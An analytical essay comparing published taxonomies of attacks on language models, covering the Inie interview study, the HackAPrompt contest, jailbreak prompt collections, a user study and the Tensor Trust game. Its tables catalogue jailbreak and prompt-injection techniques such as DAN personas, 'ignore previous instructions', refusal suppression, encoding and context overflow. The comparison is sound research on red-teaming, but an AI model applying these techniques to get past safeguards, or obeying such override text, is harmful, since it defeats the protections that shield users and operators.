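# Do independent studies of red-team attacks arrive at the same categories?

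## What red-team taxonomies classify and what agreement between them means

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military war games, where the red team plays the enemy, and was later adopted in computer security. In late 2022 the release of ChatGPT gave the public easy access to a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, and people soon began posting examples of the model breaking its own rules. Research teams have since sorted such attempts into taxonomies, some of which list the methods attackers use and others the damage an attack can do. There are now dozens of these lists, and many of their entries look alike, with role play and persuasion appearing often. Whether this resemblance counts as evidence depends on how each list was made and on what it means for two lists to agree.

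Red teaming has no settled definition. A US executive order of 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which leaves open which flaws count and who should look for them. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), examined six exercises, most of them at private companies, and found no consensus on scope or on what counts as success. Some exercises targeted a single risk, such as a threat to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Inie, Stray and Derczynski, in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), use the term more narrowly, for manual work without malicious intent, which excludes attacks generated by software. Teams with different definitions collect different attacks to classify.

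### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) records a harmless early case. Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's model GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a fixed joke phrase, and GPT-3 printed the phrase.

This is a prompt injection, attacker text that overrides the instructions an application or user gave the model. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one text, and does not reliably distinguish them. An attacker can type the overriding text directly, or plant it in an email or web page that the model will read later. The joke phrase was harmless, so no safety training would have made GPT-3 refuse to print it.

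A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection that also proposes a taxonomy called PIAtlas. Making a translation tool write computer code is only an injection, because it breaks only the application's rules. Asking a model with no application around it to play a grandmother who tells forbidden things as bedtime stories is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override. An attack can also be both, for instance when planted text makes the translation tool explain how to build a weapon. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. This confusion matters for any comparison, since a list of injections and a list of jailbreaks may differ just because their makers collected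 different things.

### Strategy, harm and the choice of axis

A strategy taxonomy sorts attacks by how the attacker makes them. A harm taxonomy sorts them by the damage or prohibited content they produce or seek. Every attack can be classified by strategy, and most can also be classified by harm. If a user asks for a drug recipe in the form of a poem, the request would go under a heading such as "change of genre" in a strategy taxonomy and "illegal drugs" in a harm taxonomy. Asking for the same recipe as a computer program changes only the strategy, while asking for a poem full of slurs changes only the harm. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed planned tests this way, using a spreadsheet with sensitive attributes such as race or age along one side and methods of attack along the other.

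An attack can also have a category in one kind of list and none in the other. The attack on the translation bot fits any strategy list that covers injections, but many harm lists have no category for it because a joke phrase hurts nobody. The same trick could do real damage if used on a bot that sends emails.

A taxonomy's axis is the property it sorts by. Strategy and harm are the broadest choices, but a team could also sort attacks by the route through which they reach the model, or by how much the attacker knows about the model. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, use computers as an example. A buyer who cares about processing power would want them grouped by processor and memory, while a buyer who cares about daily use would want them grouped by interface and by how many applications run at once.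 Neither grouping is mistaken. They advise choosing the axis at the start, based on the taxonomy's purpose. Two red-team lists can therefore differ because their makers had different purposes, even if they agree about the attacks.

### How researchers arrive at a list

Open coding means labelling raw material with categories that the researcher forms while reading it. Suppose a researcher has two hundred jailbreak prompts and no list of categories. The first prompt tells the model to speak as a film villain, and the researcher writes "villain" beside it. The next tells the model to speak as a dead relative. The two seem to work in the same way, so the researcher puts both under a broader heading, "persona". In a third prompt, the writer claims to be a police officer. This prompt belongs under "persona" if the category covers any assumed identity, but not if it covers only identities given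 to the model. The researcher has to choose a definition, writes it down, and goes back over the earlier prompts to check whether it still fits them. The definitions and the rules for doubtful cases make up a codebook, which a second person can use to label the same prompts so that the two can compare results.

Grounded theory, a sociological method that dates from 1967, requires more of a category than a common heading, according to Corbin and Strauss (1990) in *Grounded Theory Research*. In their example, a sick person describes resting between shaving and bathing, which the researcher labels "pacing". Pacing can be grouped with "self-medicating" and "watching one's diet" under a heading for the ways people keep an illness under control. The heading becomes a category only when the researcher can say under what conditions people do these things, how they do them and what the consequences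 are.

Open coding is the first stage of grounded theory. In axial coding, the researcher relates categories to their subcategories and tests those relations against the data, and in selective coding, relates everything to one core category. Other versions of the method name the stages differently. *How to do a grounded theory study*, a worked example about dental practices, uses initial, focused and theoretical coding in turn. The researcher also alternates between collecting and analyzing data, so that the first interview shapes the questions in the next, and drops concepts that do not keep proving relevant. Inie and colleagues could work this way because they were interviewing attackers. Someone sorting a fixed set of prompts can do the open coding but cannot go back and ask the writers what they were trying to do.

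Corbin and Strauss thought that another investigator using such a method "should be able to arrive at the same general scheme", given the original researcher's theoretical perspective, the same general rules for data collection and similar conditions. These requirements are demanding. Two teams that share a perspective and a source of data ought to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that a team with a different perspective or source of data would find the same categories.

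Some lists of categories come from theory or the researcher's intuition rather than from data. Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. They classed 27 as inductive (built from observed cases), 19 as deductive (derived from a theory or concept) and 24 as based on the researcher's own sense of what belonged together. The other three used different approaches. Thirty of the 73 papers did not identify their method, so Nickerson and colleagues had to guess at some of these classifications. The survey predates language models, but it suggests that readers can usually learn little from a finished list about where its categories came from.

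A list can also take its categories from earlier lists. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces HarmBench, a 2024 collection of test cases, to prior harm taxonomies and academic frameworks. When a category recurs in such a list, it shows that the makers found the category worth keeping, not that they discovered it independently. Lists built by coding raw prompts may not be fully independent either, because the researchers have often read the earlier lists and may see those categories in the data. Constant comparison, a grounded theory method of checking each new case against the old ones, is meant to guard against such preconceptions, but it is hard to judge from outside how well it worked in a given study.

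### Three ways for two lists to agree

Two taxonomies can agree in coverage, partition or names, and agreement in one does not guarantee agreement in the others. They agree in coverage if they can classify the same kinds of attack or harm, however they group them. They agree in partition if they put the same items together and keep the same items apart. They agree in names if their headings use the same words.

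Two hypothetical teams sort the same six attacks under the same two headings, "role play" and "persuasion". Team A counts an attack as role play when anyone in the conversation takes on a part, while Team B counts it only when the model does.

| What the attacker does | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tells the model to play a character without rules | Role play | Role play |
| 2. Asks the model to answer as a character in a novel | Role play | Role play |
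| 3. Claims to be a doctor | Role play | Persuasion |
| 4. Claims to be the model's developer | Role play | Persuasion |
| 5. Claims that there is an emergency | Persuasion | Persuasion |
| 6. Asks for a little, then for slightly more each turn | Persuasion | Persuasion |

The two lists have the same headings and the same coverage, since each has a place for all six attacks. Their partition, meaning how they group the attacks, can be compared pair by pair. Six attacks make fifteen pairs. Both teams group the same three pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6) and separate the same four, so they agree on seven pairs and disagree on the other eight. Formal measures of agreement start from counts like these and then correct for matches expected by chance.

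Red-team taxonomies can group the same attacks differently. Inie and colleagues put both attackers' claims of authority and personas for the model under "roleplaying". Damianakis and Psounis put personas for the model under "scenario framing", but put a human's claim to a role under "social engineering".

Studies can use the same name for different attacks. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro used "goal hijacking" for attacks that make a model drop its task and print a target phrase, as the translation bot did, and they treated it as a type of prompt injection. Inie and colleagues used the name more widely, for redirecting a story from within, and placed it in a group of fictional strategies. Studies can also use different names for the same attack. The sixth attack in the table is called "escalating" in the interview study and, according to that study, "foot-in-the-door" in later research. Damianakis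 and Psounis place its many-turn form, known as a crescendo, under "commitment".

Partition is also harder to define when an attack can belong to several categories, as in a multi-label scheme. Nickerson and colleagues rule this out by defining a taxonomy as one or more dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, where every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. But attacks on language models often combine methods. For example, a persona inside a fake system message belongs to two of the classes in PIAtlas. Whether two schemes keep such attacks together depends on whether "together" means sharing every category or at least one.

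### What depends on the categories

Testers cannot try every possible input, so they use categories to describe how much they have tested. Benchmarks report results by category, companies that run bug bounties (paying outsiders who report flaws) must specify which kinds of flaw qualify, and risk assessments list the threats considered. In each case, covering every category gives the impression that the testing was complete.

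Raw attack counts would be a poor substitute for categories because they don't show which risks were tested. Feffer and colleagues describe testers on a time limit who returned repeatedly to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there, and they warn that areas that are harder to attack may go entirely untested. Sorting attacks into categories reveals such a gap only if the list of categories includes the neglected area. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners, argue that red-team datasets define what counts as harm and so limit what a test can find.

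The two invented teams show how much a claim of completeness can depend on the list of categories. Suppose a tester tries attacks 3 and 5, the false doctor and the false emergency. These cover both of Team A's categories, but Team B classifies both as persuasion, so its role play category remains untested. Damianakis and Psounis sensibly recommend that every benchmark publish its coverage by category, but two readers will interpret the figures the same way only if they divide the attacks the same way.

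Researchers have interpreted the existing lists in opposite ways. Inie and colleagues, working from interviews, treated an earlier list as support for their own, calling their categories "comparable" to those another team had drawn from 78 jailbreak prompts on a website. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 schemes and concluded that no two categorize attack construction in the same way. These interpretations conflict only if both are about where the boundaries between categories fall, since lists can cover comparable attacks and still divide them differently.

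## Strategies found in expert interviews and in a prompt-hacking competition

Two of the early strategy lists draw on very different evidence. Inie and colleagues interviewed experienced attackers in December 2022 and January 2023 about how they worked. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues ran a public contest in May and June 2023 and analyzed the entrants' prompts in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). Both groups attacked models of roughly the same generation, so differences between the lists probably reflect how each team collected its attacks more than changes in the technology.

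### The interview study

Inie and colleagues first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking. At the end of each interview, they asked whom else they should talk to, a method known as snowball sampling. The 28 participants included professors, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Riley Goodside, who carried out the translation attack on GPT-3, and Simon Willison, who wrote about it, took part. The researchers also approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview.

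The interviewers considered 28 interviews enough because new ones had largely stopped changing the categories, which grounded theorists call saturation. Saturation is weaker evidence that the categories are complete when it comes from a small group whose members copy each other. One participant guessed that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and described group chats in which they adopted and reworked each other's ideas. Even professional red teamers said they built their repertoires from Twitter. Snowball sampling recruits people through such connections, so the interviews could reach saturation without including attackers outside the group.

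The interviewers explained the aims of the study only at the end, and they varied the order and wording of their questions. In interviews after the first, they made sure to ask for a live demonstration, because concrete examples made the conversation more productive. The recordings totaled 1,603 minutes, or just under an hour per participant.

Coding took four rounds. In round A, two of the researchers annotated three interviews together. One of the three interviewees then joined them as a coder because they valued his knowledge of the societal side of the subject. In round B, the three coders divided ten interviews among themselves and worked alone. In round C, they annotated two more together, discussed how they were using the tags, and wrote descriptions for many of them. Inie coded the remaining 13 alone in round D. Thus 23 of the 28 interviews had only one coder, and ten of those were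 coded before the team wrote the tag descriptions. Inie and colleagues report no rate of agreement between coders, so it is hard to know whether someone else would have tagged the same passages in the same way.

This work produced 265 tags on more than 2,000 highlighted passages. Many of the tags concerned motives, worries or metaphors for the model rather than methods of attack. For the strategy list, the team used 190 passages tagged "strategy" and 134 tagged "tool", their label for a specific approach. They reread these passages, noted what each approach involved, and sorted the approaches into specific techniques and broader strategies. Then they checked their descriptions against what participants had said in the passages.

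The final list has 5 categories, 12 strategies and 35 techniques. The technique names are mostly the participants' own words, while the researchers invented the names of the strategies and categories.

| Category | Strategy | What the attacker does | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Code & encode | Writes the request, or asks for the answer, in code or an encoding | iPython; Base64; ROT13; SQL; matrices; transformer translatable tokens; stop sequences |
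| Language | Prompt injection | Overrides the developer's instructions with text that looks like an instruction | Ignore previous instructions; strong arm attack; stop sequences |
| Language | Stylizing | Changes tone or wording to make the desired output more likely | Formal language; servile language; synonymous language; capitalizing; give examples |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion & manipulation | Uses moves that might convince or mislead a person | Distraction; escalating; reverse psychology |
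| Rhetoric | Socratic questioning | Refers indirectly to a social group, without slurs, to bring out bias | Identity characteristics; social hierarchies |
| Possible worlds | Emulations | Has the model imitate a computer system | Unreal computing |
| Possible worlds | World building | Describes a setting where the usual restrictions do not hold | Opposite world; scenarios |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres | Asks for the content in another form of writing | Poetry; games; forum posts |
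| Fictionalizing | Re-storying | Works inside an existing story to change where it leads | Goal hijacking |
| Fictionalizing | Roleplaying | Takes on a role or gives one to the model | Claim authority; DAN; personas |
| Stratagems | Scattershot | Tries again under fresh or more random conditions | Regenerate response; clean slate; changing temperature |
| Stratagems | Meta-prompting | Asks the model itself to help with the attack | Perspective-shifting; ask for examples |

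Base64 and ROT13 are simple ways of encoding text. Stop sequences mark the end of a text. They appear under two strategies, so the list has 34 distinct techniques. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and "transformer translatable tokens" exploits oddities in that process. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. DAN stands for "Do Anything Now", a well-known template for a persona without restrictions.

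The strategies are sometimes hard to tell apart. "Possible worlds" is meant for settings with different ethics or physics, and "fictionalizing" for existing genres and characters. Inie and colleagues cite the grandmother attack as an example of distraction, because the attacker uses an unrelated context to get something past the filter, but the model also clearly takes on a role.

The list also contains some ordinary good practice unrelated to breaking rules. The participant quoted on formal language was explaining how to write clear instructions. The same person gave the example for "claim authority", observing that a model answers programming questions more accurately when the user writes like a professor giving an assignment. Inie and colleagues excluded most ordinary uses of the models from their analysis, but they acknowledge that participants often did not clearly distinguish intended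 from adversarial use.

The list covers the strategies they found in these interviews, and they do not claim that it is complete. They expected many of the entries to be out of date by publication, and they think specific techniques go out of date sooner than strategies. One participant had already noticed that classic prompt injection did not seem to work on Anthropic's model, and wondered whether it had worked only from early to late 2022.

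Inie and colleagues also mostly avoid counting participants, because a method used by one person is still a method. This is sensible for finding out which methods exist, but readers can't tell from the list which ones are common. For example, all the participants described some form of stylizing, while other entries in the table come from a single person's remark.

### The HackAPrompt contest

HackAPrompt attracted more than 2,800 entrants from over 50 countries, who wrote more than 600,000 prompts and competed for $37,500 in prizes. Each of the ten challenges gave entrants a template that told a model to do a job, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and had a gap for the entrant's text. The entrant had to fill the gap so that the model abandoned the job and produced a fixed output. In nine challenges this output was the phrase "I have been PWNED", hacker slang for being beaten,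 and in the other it was a secret key hidden in the template. Schulhoff and colleagues chose these targets because software could check them and because they did not want entrants to generate anything harmful.

Later challenges added defences. Some banned certain words from the input. One had a "sandwich defence", with instructions before and after the entrant's text, and another fed the model's first answer into a second prompt. The ninth put a backslash in front of every character and rejected any input containing any of the letters p, w, n, e or d. Entrants solved these nine challenges within the first few days. The tenth accepted only emojis, and nobody solved it.

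Entrants could attack any of three models: GPT-3, ChatGPT or the open model FlanT5-XXL. The score for a successful prompt was

*d* × (10,000 − *n*),

where *d* is the difficulty of the challenge, from 1 to 10, and *n* is the length of the prompt in tokens. The organizers doubled the score for ChatGPT, which had been harder to attack in their own tests. A 500-token prompt that beat ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 therefore earned 2 × 3 × 9,500 = 57,000 points. (The formula in the paper has 100,000 where this one has 10,000, but the paper's worked example and the scores on the leaderboard fit the smaller number.)

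If two teams had solved the same challenges on the same models, only the length penalty could separate them, even though 500 tokens reduced the points by just 5%.

The organizers kept separate collections of 560,161 anonymous attempts from the practice site, of which 7.7% succeeded, and 41,596 prompts from official submissions, of which 83.2% succeeded. These rates are for 2023 models, and the second is higher mainly because people practised before they submitted.

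### The 29 techniques

Schulhoff and colleagues started with techniques from earlier papers, merged duplicates, and added attacks from the contest that nobody had described before. Their final list has 29 techniques for "prompt hacking", their umbrella term for prompt injection and jailbreaking. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, they treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. In a 2024 revision, they defined the two separately but still counted 29 techniques.

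They call the list a "taxonomical ontology" because it includes two types of link between techniques. A kind-of link joins a technique to a broader one. For example, using typos to get a word past a filter is a kind of obfuscation. A part-of link joins an attack to one of its ingredients. A special case attack, which presents the attacker's demand as an exception to the model's task, usually contains a simple instruction and words that mark the exception. The interview list has only kind-of links, since each technique belongs to a strategy and each strategy to a category.

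The table below gives most of the techniques.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Related techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction | Adds a single instruction | |
| Compound instruction | Gives two or more instructions | Context ignoring (tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions) |
| Context switching | Changes the surrounding text so that the model is easier to control | Context continuation (extends the existing prompt); context termination (closes it and starts another); separators |
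| Special case | Presents the instruction as an exception to the task | |
| Few shot | Supplies a pattern of inputs and outputs for the model to continue | Defined dictionary (puts such a pattern in the form of a lookup table) |
| Refusal suppression | Forbids the words that the model would use to refuse | |
| Style injection | Demands a style in which a refusal is less likely | |
| Instruction repetition | Makes the same request several times | |
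| Distractor instructions | Mixes the real instruction with unrelated ones | Negated distractor instructions (tells the model not to follow some of them) |
| Obfuscation | Hides words by encoding or altering them | Syntactic transformation; typos; translation |
| Task deflection | Disguises the real task as another one | Fill in the blank; text completion as instruction; payload splitting (gives the text in pieces for the model to join) |
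| Cognitive hacking | Sets up a role that makes the model easier to control | Virtualization (does this gradually, over several prompts) |
| Recursive | Makes one model write an instruction that a second model will follow | |
| Context overflow | Adds so much text that the model has little room to answer | |
| Anomalous token | Uses a rare token that the model misreads | |

HackAPrompt's list is a multi-label scheme, since one prompt can use several of its techniques. The paper's example of a few shot attack is also a context termination attack, because it closes the original prompt and opens a new one.

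The list also classifies attacks by more than one criterion. When Damianakis and Psounis compared it with their own taxonomy of how attackers construct injections, they could not place every entry. They left out recursive attacks because these are defined by their target, a second model that checks the first. They also left out indirect prompt injection, which Schulhoff and colleagues define in an appendix, because it is defined by how the text reaches the model.

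Not all of the 29 techniques on the list came up in the contest, which had 2,800 entrants. Virtualization takes several prompts, but each challenge accepted only one input. Schulhoff and colleagues describe anomalous token attacks as theoretical.

Schulhoff and colleagues estimated how common the techniques were by giving GPT-4 their definitions and having it classify 1,000 of the prompts. GPT-4's labels agreed with their own about 75% of the time. They do not report how many prompts they labelled by hand for this check, or whether GPT-4 had to match all of a prompt's labels or just one. The 1,000-prompt sample was small, about one prompt in 600, and they do not explain how they drew it.

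Simple and compound instructions appeared in almost every prompt. In the text, Schulhoff and colleagues name context ignoring as the most common of the remaining types, but in the caption to the results chart they name context continuation. Both the 2023 and 2024 versions contain this contradiction. It matters because the researchers offer the distribution as a guide to where defenders should concentrate. A filter that searches for phrases about ignoring instructions would miss an attack that continues from the template.

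### What the interviews captured

Some attack techniques don't show up in the text of a prompt. In the interview study, "clean slate" means starting a new session because the earlier conversation has begun to influence the model's output. One participant explained that once a model starts putting werewolves in a story, the only remedy is to undo the conversation until there are no more werewolves. The attacker may then type the same words again. Regenerating a response and changing the temperature also leave the words unchanged, so a researcher with only a file of prompts would miss the whole scattershot strategy.

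These habits were also of little use in the contest, because every attempt began with a fresh template and the organizers re-ran submissions at the least random settings available. As a substitute, the third-place team added or deleted single characters, such as spaces, to get a variety of similar outputs, and called this "harnessing randomness". This resembles the scattershot strategy, but it appears only in the team's own account of its methods and is not one of the 29 techniques.

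Interviews can also reveal what an attacker wants. In Socratic questioning, for example, an attacker may ask the model for a story about a violent criminal to see which social group the model assigns the criminal to. That purpose makes the request an attack. Someone coding the prompt without knowing the purpose would probably classify it as fiction or not count it as an attack.

Interviews are a poor way to find out whether a technique works. Attackers can be wrong about why they succeeded, and a demonstration on a shared screen shows only one attempt. Several interviewees thought tone mattered, and one recommended servile words such as "gladly". In the contest data, "please" was among the 50 most common words but appeared significantly less often in successful prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that treating a model like a person does not necessarily help. But the scoring may also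 explain the result, since entrants lost points for every token and so had a reason to delete "please" from a working prompt whether or not it helped.

### What the contest rewarded

Schulhoff and colleagues asked the top three teams to describe their methods, and their accounts show how much effort went into shortening prompts. On the second day, a member of the second-placed team wrote a script to display token counts on the submission page so the team could compare its prompts with the leader's. The same team later submitted 22,000 prompts for FlanT5-XXL alone, some generated by a program that tried short combinations. The third-placed team would first get the target phrase to appear somewhere in the answer, then check that small changes did not break the prompt, remove everything else from the answer, and finally reduce the number of tokens.

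On the ninth challenge, the winning team wrote dozens of scripts that presented the target phrase as the correct answer in some setting, such as an ethical hacking competition, a test or a puzzle. Their first solution needed thousands of tokens. They found another approach that took about 950, cut it by hand to about 500, and then used software to reduce it to 227 by keeping only the essential keywords and characters. Someone classifying the final version would see few of the ideas that led to it. The practice site preserved many unfinished attempts but did not record who wrote them, so nobody can use it to follow one entrant's thinking from draft to draft.

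The demand for an exact phrase also affected the results. Models often ended the phrase with a full stop, which made an otherwise successful attack fail, so many entrants added a second instruction about punctuation. By Schulhoff and colleagues' definition, a second instruction turns a simple instruction attack into a compound one, and their example of a compound instruction is a request for the phrase without a full stop. The way the contest marked answers may partly explain why compound instructions were nearly universal in this data.

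Context overflow, which Schulhoff and colleagues highlight as a new discovery, depended even more on the rules. ChatGPT tended to produce the phrase and then add more text, which did not count as a success. The model could handle only 4,097 tokens, including the input and the answer. One team realized that adding thousands of tokens to the input would leave room for only the phrase. According to the second-placed team, this was possible because the organizers had forgotten to set an output limit for ChatGPT in the official evaluator, although they had set one for the other models.

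The contest penalized long prompts, but the double score for ChatGPT made up for the length of an overflow prompt. The second-placed team cut its overflow prompt for the ninth challenge to 4,041 tokens, which at difficulty 9 scored 2 × 9 × 5,959 = 107,262 points. Even the shortest possible prompt for FlanT5-XXL would have scored less than 90,000. The technique has a much narrower use outside the contest, because leaving a model room for only five tokens doesn't help an attacker who wants a long set of instructions.

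Several teams used context overflow, but not all of them discovered it independently. Learn Prompting's *Inside HackAPrompt 1.0* (2024), an account from the organizers, describes one team that saw a rival jump ahead on the leaderboard. The team worked out from the scores for each level that the rival had used more than 4,000 tokens, and began to suspect that the length was necessary. The second-placed team also recognized the trick from another team's token count.

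The defences in each challenge also influenced the attacks. Entrants used Chinese in the ninth challenge because the inserted backslashes split English words into separate letters, while a single Chinese character can have meaning on its own. Banned words gave entrants a reason to misspell or encode the target phrase. With different filters, the same people would probably have used a different mix of techniques.

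Later contests have also rewarded short prompts. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the organizers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and other competitors could "steal" the prize with a shorter one. Competitors may therefore have cut some wording from their prompts in the same way.

### The artificial goal

Inie and colleagues questioned whether HackAPrompt's goal had influenced the entrants' strategies, since almost every challenge had the same target phrase. They did not test this. The winners' reports suggest the question was justified, because the teams spent much of their time on full stops and token counts, which would matter little to someone trying to get a drug recipe.

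Schulhoff and colleagues argue that their contest closely simulates real attacks. An attacker who wants a model to trigger an action in another program may need it to produce an exact command, much as contestants needed it to produce an exact phrase. They add that some developers limit the length of user input as a defence, which gives real attackers a reason to be brief. Both arguments are reasonable for attacks on applications. Learn Prompting announced that the second contest, HackAPrompt 2.0, would have a wider scope that included AI agents and robotics systems.

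Schulhoff and colleagues also treat the phrase as a stand-in for harmful text, assuming that someone who can make a model print an arbitrary phrase may be able to make it print toxic content. This is less convincing, because safety training gave the models little reason to refuse a harmless phrase. Entrants had to overcome a template that told the model to do something else, and they seldom needed to talk it out of a refusal. Two of the techniques on the list that do target refusals, refusal suppression and style injection, came from an earlier paper on jailbreaks. The list has no heading for persuasion, but persuasion was unlikely to appear in a contest with a harmless target.

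## Strategies found in collected prompts, user studies and later red-team exercises

Other teams have built strategy lists from jailbreaks posted online, sessions with recruited users, games, and professional and classroom red teaming. In some studies, researchers sorted the attacks by reading every prompt and discussing their labels, while in others software proposed the groups or the attackers labelled their own attacks.

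### Prompts posted online

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, collected 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared ways around ChatGPT's restrictions. They treated a jailbreak prompt as a template into which the user inserts a forbidden question. Three of the researchers sorted the templates separately, starting from eight patterns published by Learn Prompting, whose makers ran HackAPrompt. They then compared results, merged some patterns, added others and sorted the templates again until they agreed.

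They call this open coding, even though their first categories did not come from the prompts. They report reaching a consensus, but not how often they disagreed before discussing the prompts. The final list has ten patterns in three types, and a prompt can have more than one pattern.

| Type | Prompts | What the attacker does | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | 76 | Changes the setting of the conversation but still asks the same question | Character role play; assumed responsibility; research experiment |
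| Attention shifting | 5 | Changes the setting and also the apparent task, for instance from answering a question to continuing a text | Text continuation; logical reasoning; program execution; translation |
| Privilege escalation | 14 | Tries to get the restrictions themselves lifted | Superior model; sudo mode; simulate jailbreaking |

"Sudo" is a command that gives a computer user an administrator's powers.

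Judging by the number of test runs that Liu and colleagues report for each pattern, 70 of the 78 prompts used character role play and 62 used assumed responsibility. Seven of the ten patterns appeared in three prompts or fewer, and translation appeared in only one, so a slightly different sample could have produced a shorter list.

The paper also defines each pattern in a single line and leaves the details to a website. When Damianakis and Psounis matched this list to their own taxonomy, they gave two possible meanings for "assumed responsibility", a pattern that applies to most of the collection. The attacker might be shifting responsibility for the answer, or might be telling the model that it has a duty to help.

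Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gathered 448 prompts for *Don't Listen To Me* from a wider range of places, including Jailbreak Chat, Reddit, Discord and GitHub. They left out prompts that forum users had voted down and kept only those that read as natural, logically structured text. The second rule excludes attacks made of garbled characters, so their list was very unlikely to have a category for them.

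Three researchers each went through the prompts and drew up their own categories and patterns, then refined them together into a codebook. Two coders used the codebook to label the prompts and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.873. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect, so this is a high score. It shows that two people could apply the finished definitions consistently, but not that they would have come up with the same definitions separately. Yu and colleagues do not specify whether the kappa refers to the five categories or the ten patterns.

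| Category | Prompts | What the attacker does | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised intent | 10 | Presents the request as harmless | Research and testing; joking pretext |
| Role play | 141 | Has the model act out a character or a scene | Defined persona; imagined scenario |
| Structured response | 42 | Dictates the form of the answer | Language translation; text continuation; program execution |
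| Virtual AI simulation | 218 | Has the model imitate a different AI model or a special mode of itself | Superior mode; opposite mode; alternate model |
| Hybrid strategies | 37 | Combines several strategies | |

Nearly half of the prompts are virtual AI simulations, probably in part because the researchers removed exact duplicates but deliberately kept every version of well-known prompts such as DAN.

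The hybrid category lets each prompt have just one label, whereas Liu and colleagues allowed several. The counts therefore sum to the number of prompts, but they don't show which strategies each hybrid combines. For example, a prompt that describes a lawless fictional world and then asks the model to imitate another AI inside it counts as a hybrid and adds nothing to the totals for role play or virtual AI simulation.

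### Ninety-two users with one request

The same team also watched people write jailbreaks. They recruited 92 participants through social media and word of mouth, all of whom had used ChatGPT before. The researchers classed the half who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 as novices, and the other half as experts. Within each group, 23 people could use ChatGPT to help them write prompts and 23 could not.

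Every participant's goal was to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples, to avoid suggesting strategies. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop when they wanted.

The researchers reviewed the attempts separately, then agreed on a second codebook with three themes and eight codes. They report no agreement figure for this codebook.

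| Theme | Codes |
|---|---|
| Direct query | Initial direct input; minimal modification |
| Resemble existing prompts | Disguised intent; role play; virtual AI simulation |
| AI-assisted prompt design | Model as co-designer; model for prompt engineering; model as proxy |

Most novices (39 of 46) and 11 of the 46 experts began by asking directly for the story, and all of these requests failed. Experts mostly imitated prompts they already knew, and often reused details such as the name DAN. Yu and colleagues report that novices came up with similar strategies on their own and worded them in more varied ways. Some novices also presented the request as a way of keeping people safe, a pattern missing from the 448 collected prompts. The researchers named it "protective imperative" and placed it under disguised intent. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed response.

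This is some evidence that people can arrive at the same strategies without copying each other. But some of the novices were not complete beginners, and half of them could ask ChatGPT for ideas. When participants asked it for excuses or scenarios, some of its suggestions already appeared in existing prompts. The coders had also just finished sorting 448 prompts, and three of the eight codes in the new codebook are categories from the old one. Someone who had never seen the first codebook might have grouped the novices' attempts differently.

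The study's rules also limited attacks that build up slowly. The researchers told participants to keep each query to a single conversation, so that earlier queries would not influence later ones. In a survey afterwards, one participant suggested moving gradually from a harmless request to the forbidden one. The researchers tried this, but the model began to refuse about halfway through.

### Games and contests sorted by software

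Researchers can read every prompt in a collection of a few hundred, but not in *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), which gathered 126,808 attacks through an online game. Each player guards a bank account with instructions telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the player's secret code. Other players, who don't know the code, try to make the model reveal it or grant access without it.

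To find strategies, the researchers ran a topic model on 3,912 distinct attacks that had probably succeeded. A topic model is a statistical method for finding groups of words or word fragments that tend to occur in the same texts. The model produced 41 topics. The researchers read ten examples from each, described the strategy, dropped topics with no coherent meaning and merged similar ones, which left 16 strategies.

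| Strategy | What the attacker does | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Asks or orders the model to give the prompt or grant access | 374 |
| Repeated characters | Starts with the same characters many times over | 304 |
| Response prefix | Tells the model how to begin its answer | 221 |
| End ambiguity | Implies that the preceding text was unclear or wrong | 193 |
| Update instructions | Adds to or cancels the model's instructions | 161 |
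| Write code | Asks for code, pseudocode or a manual | 126 |
| Sentient door | Has the model play a door with a new access code | 109 |
| Rare token | Includes one particular token that the model mishandles | 83 |
| Creative writing | Asks for a poem, rap or story that contains the password | 52 |
| Access code placeholder | Enters a phrase such as "correct access code" | 51 |
| Execute code | Asks the model to run code that prints the target phrase | 35 |
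| Check understanding | Asks the model to confirm its instructions by explaining them | 31 |
| No spaces | Leaves out the spaces between words | 29 |
| Few-shot | Gives examples of the model granting access | 26 |
| Roleplay | Has the model play a being that reveals the password | 22 |
| Binary | Writes the input in binary | 22 |

The counts add up to 1,839, so fewer than half of the attacks fell into any of the 16 strategies. Toyer and colleagues call the frequencies very rough estimates.

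Because a topic model groups text that looks alike, the list gives one category to a single rare token and another to a single popular role-play script about a sentient door. A human reader would probably put the door script under role play. Some of these groups also grew by copying, since players could see every attack made against their own accounts and reused the ones that worked. The door script and the rare token both spread this way, so their counts do not represent separate inventions.

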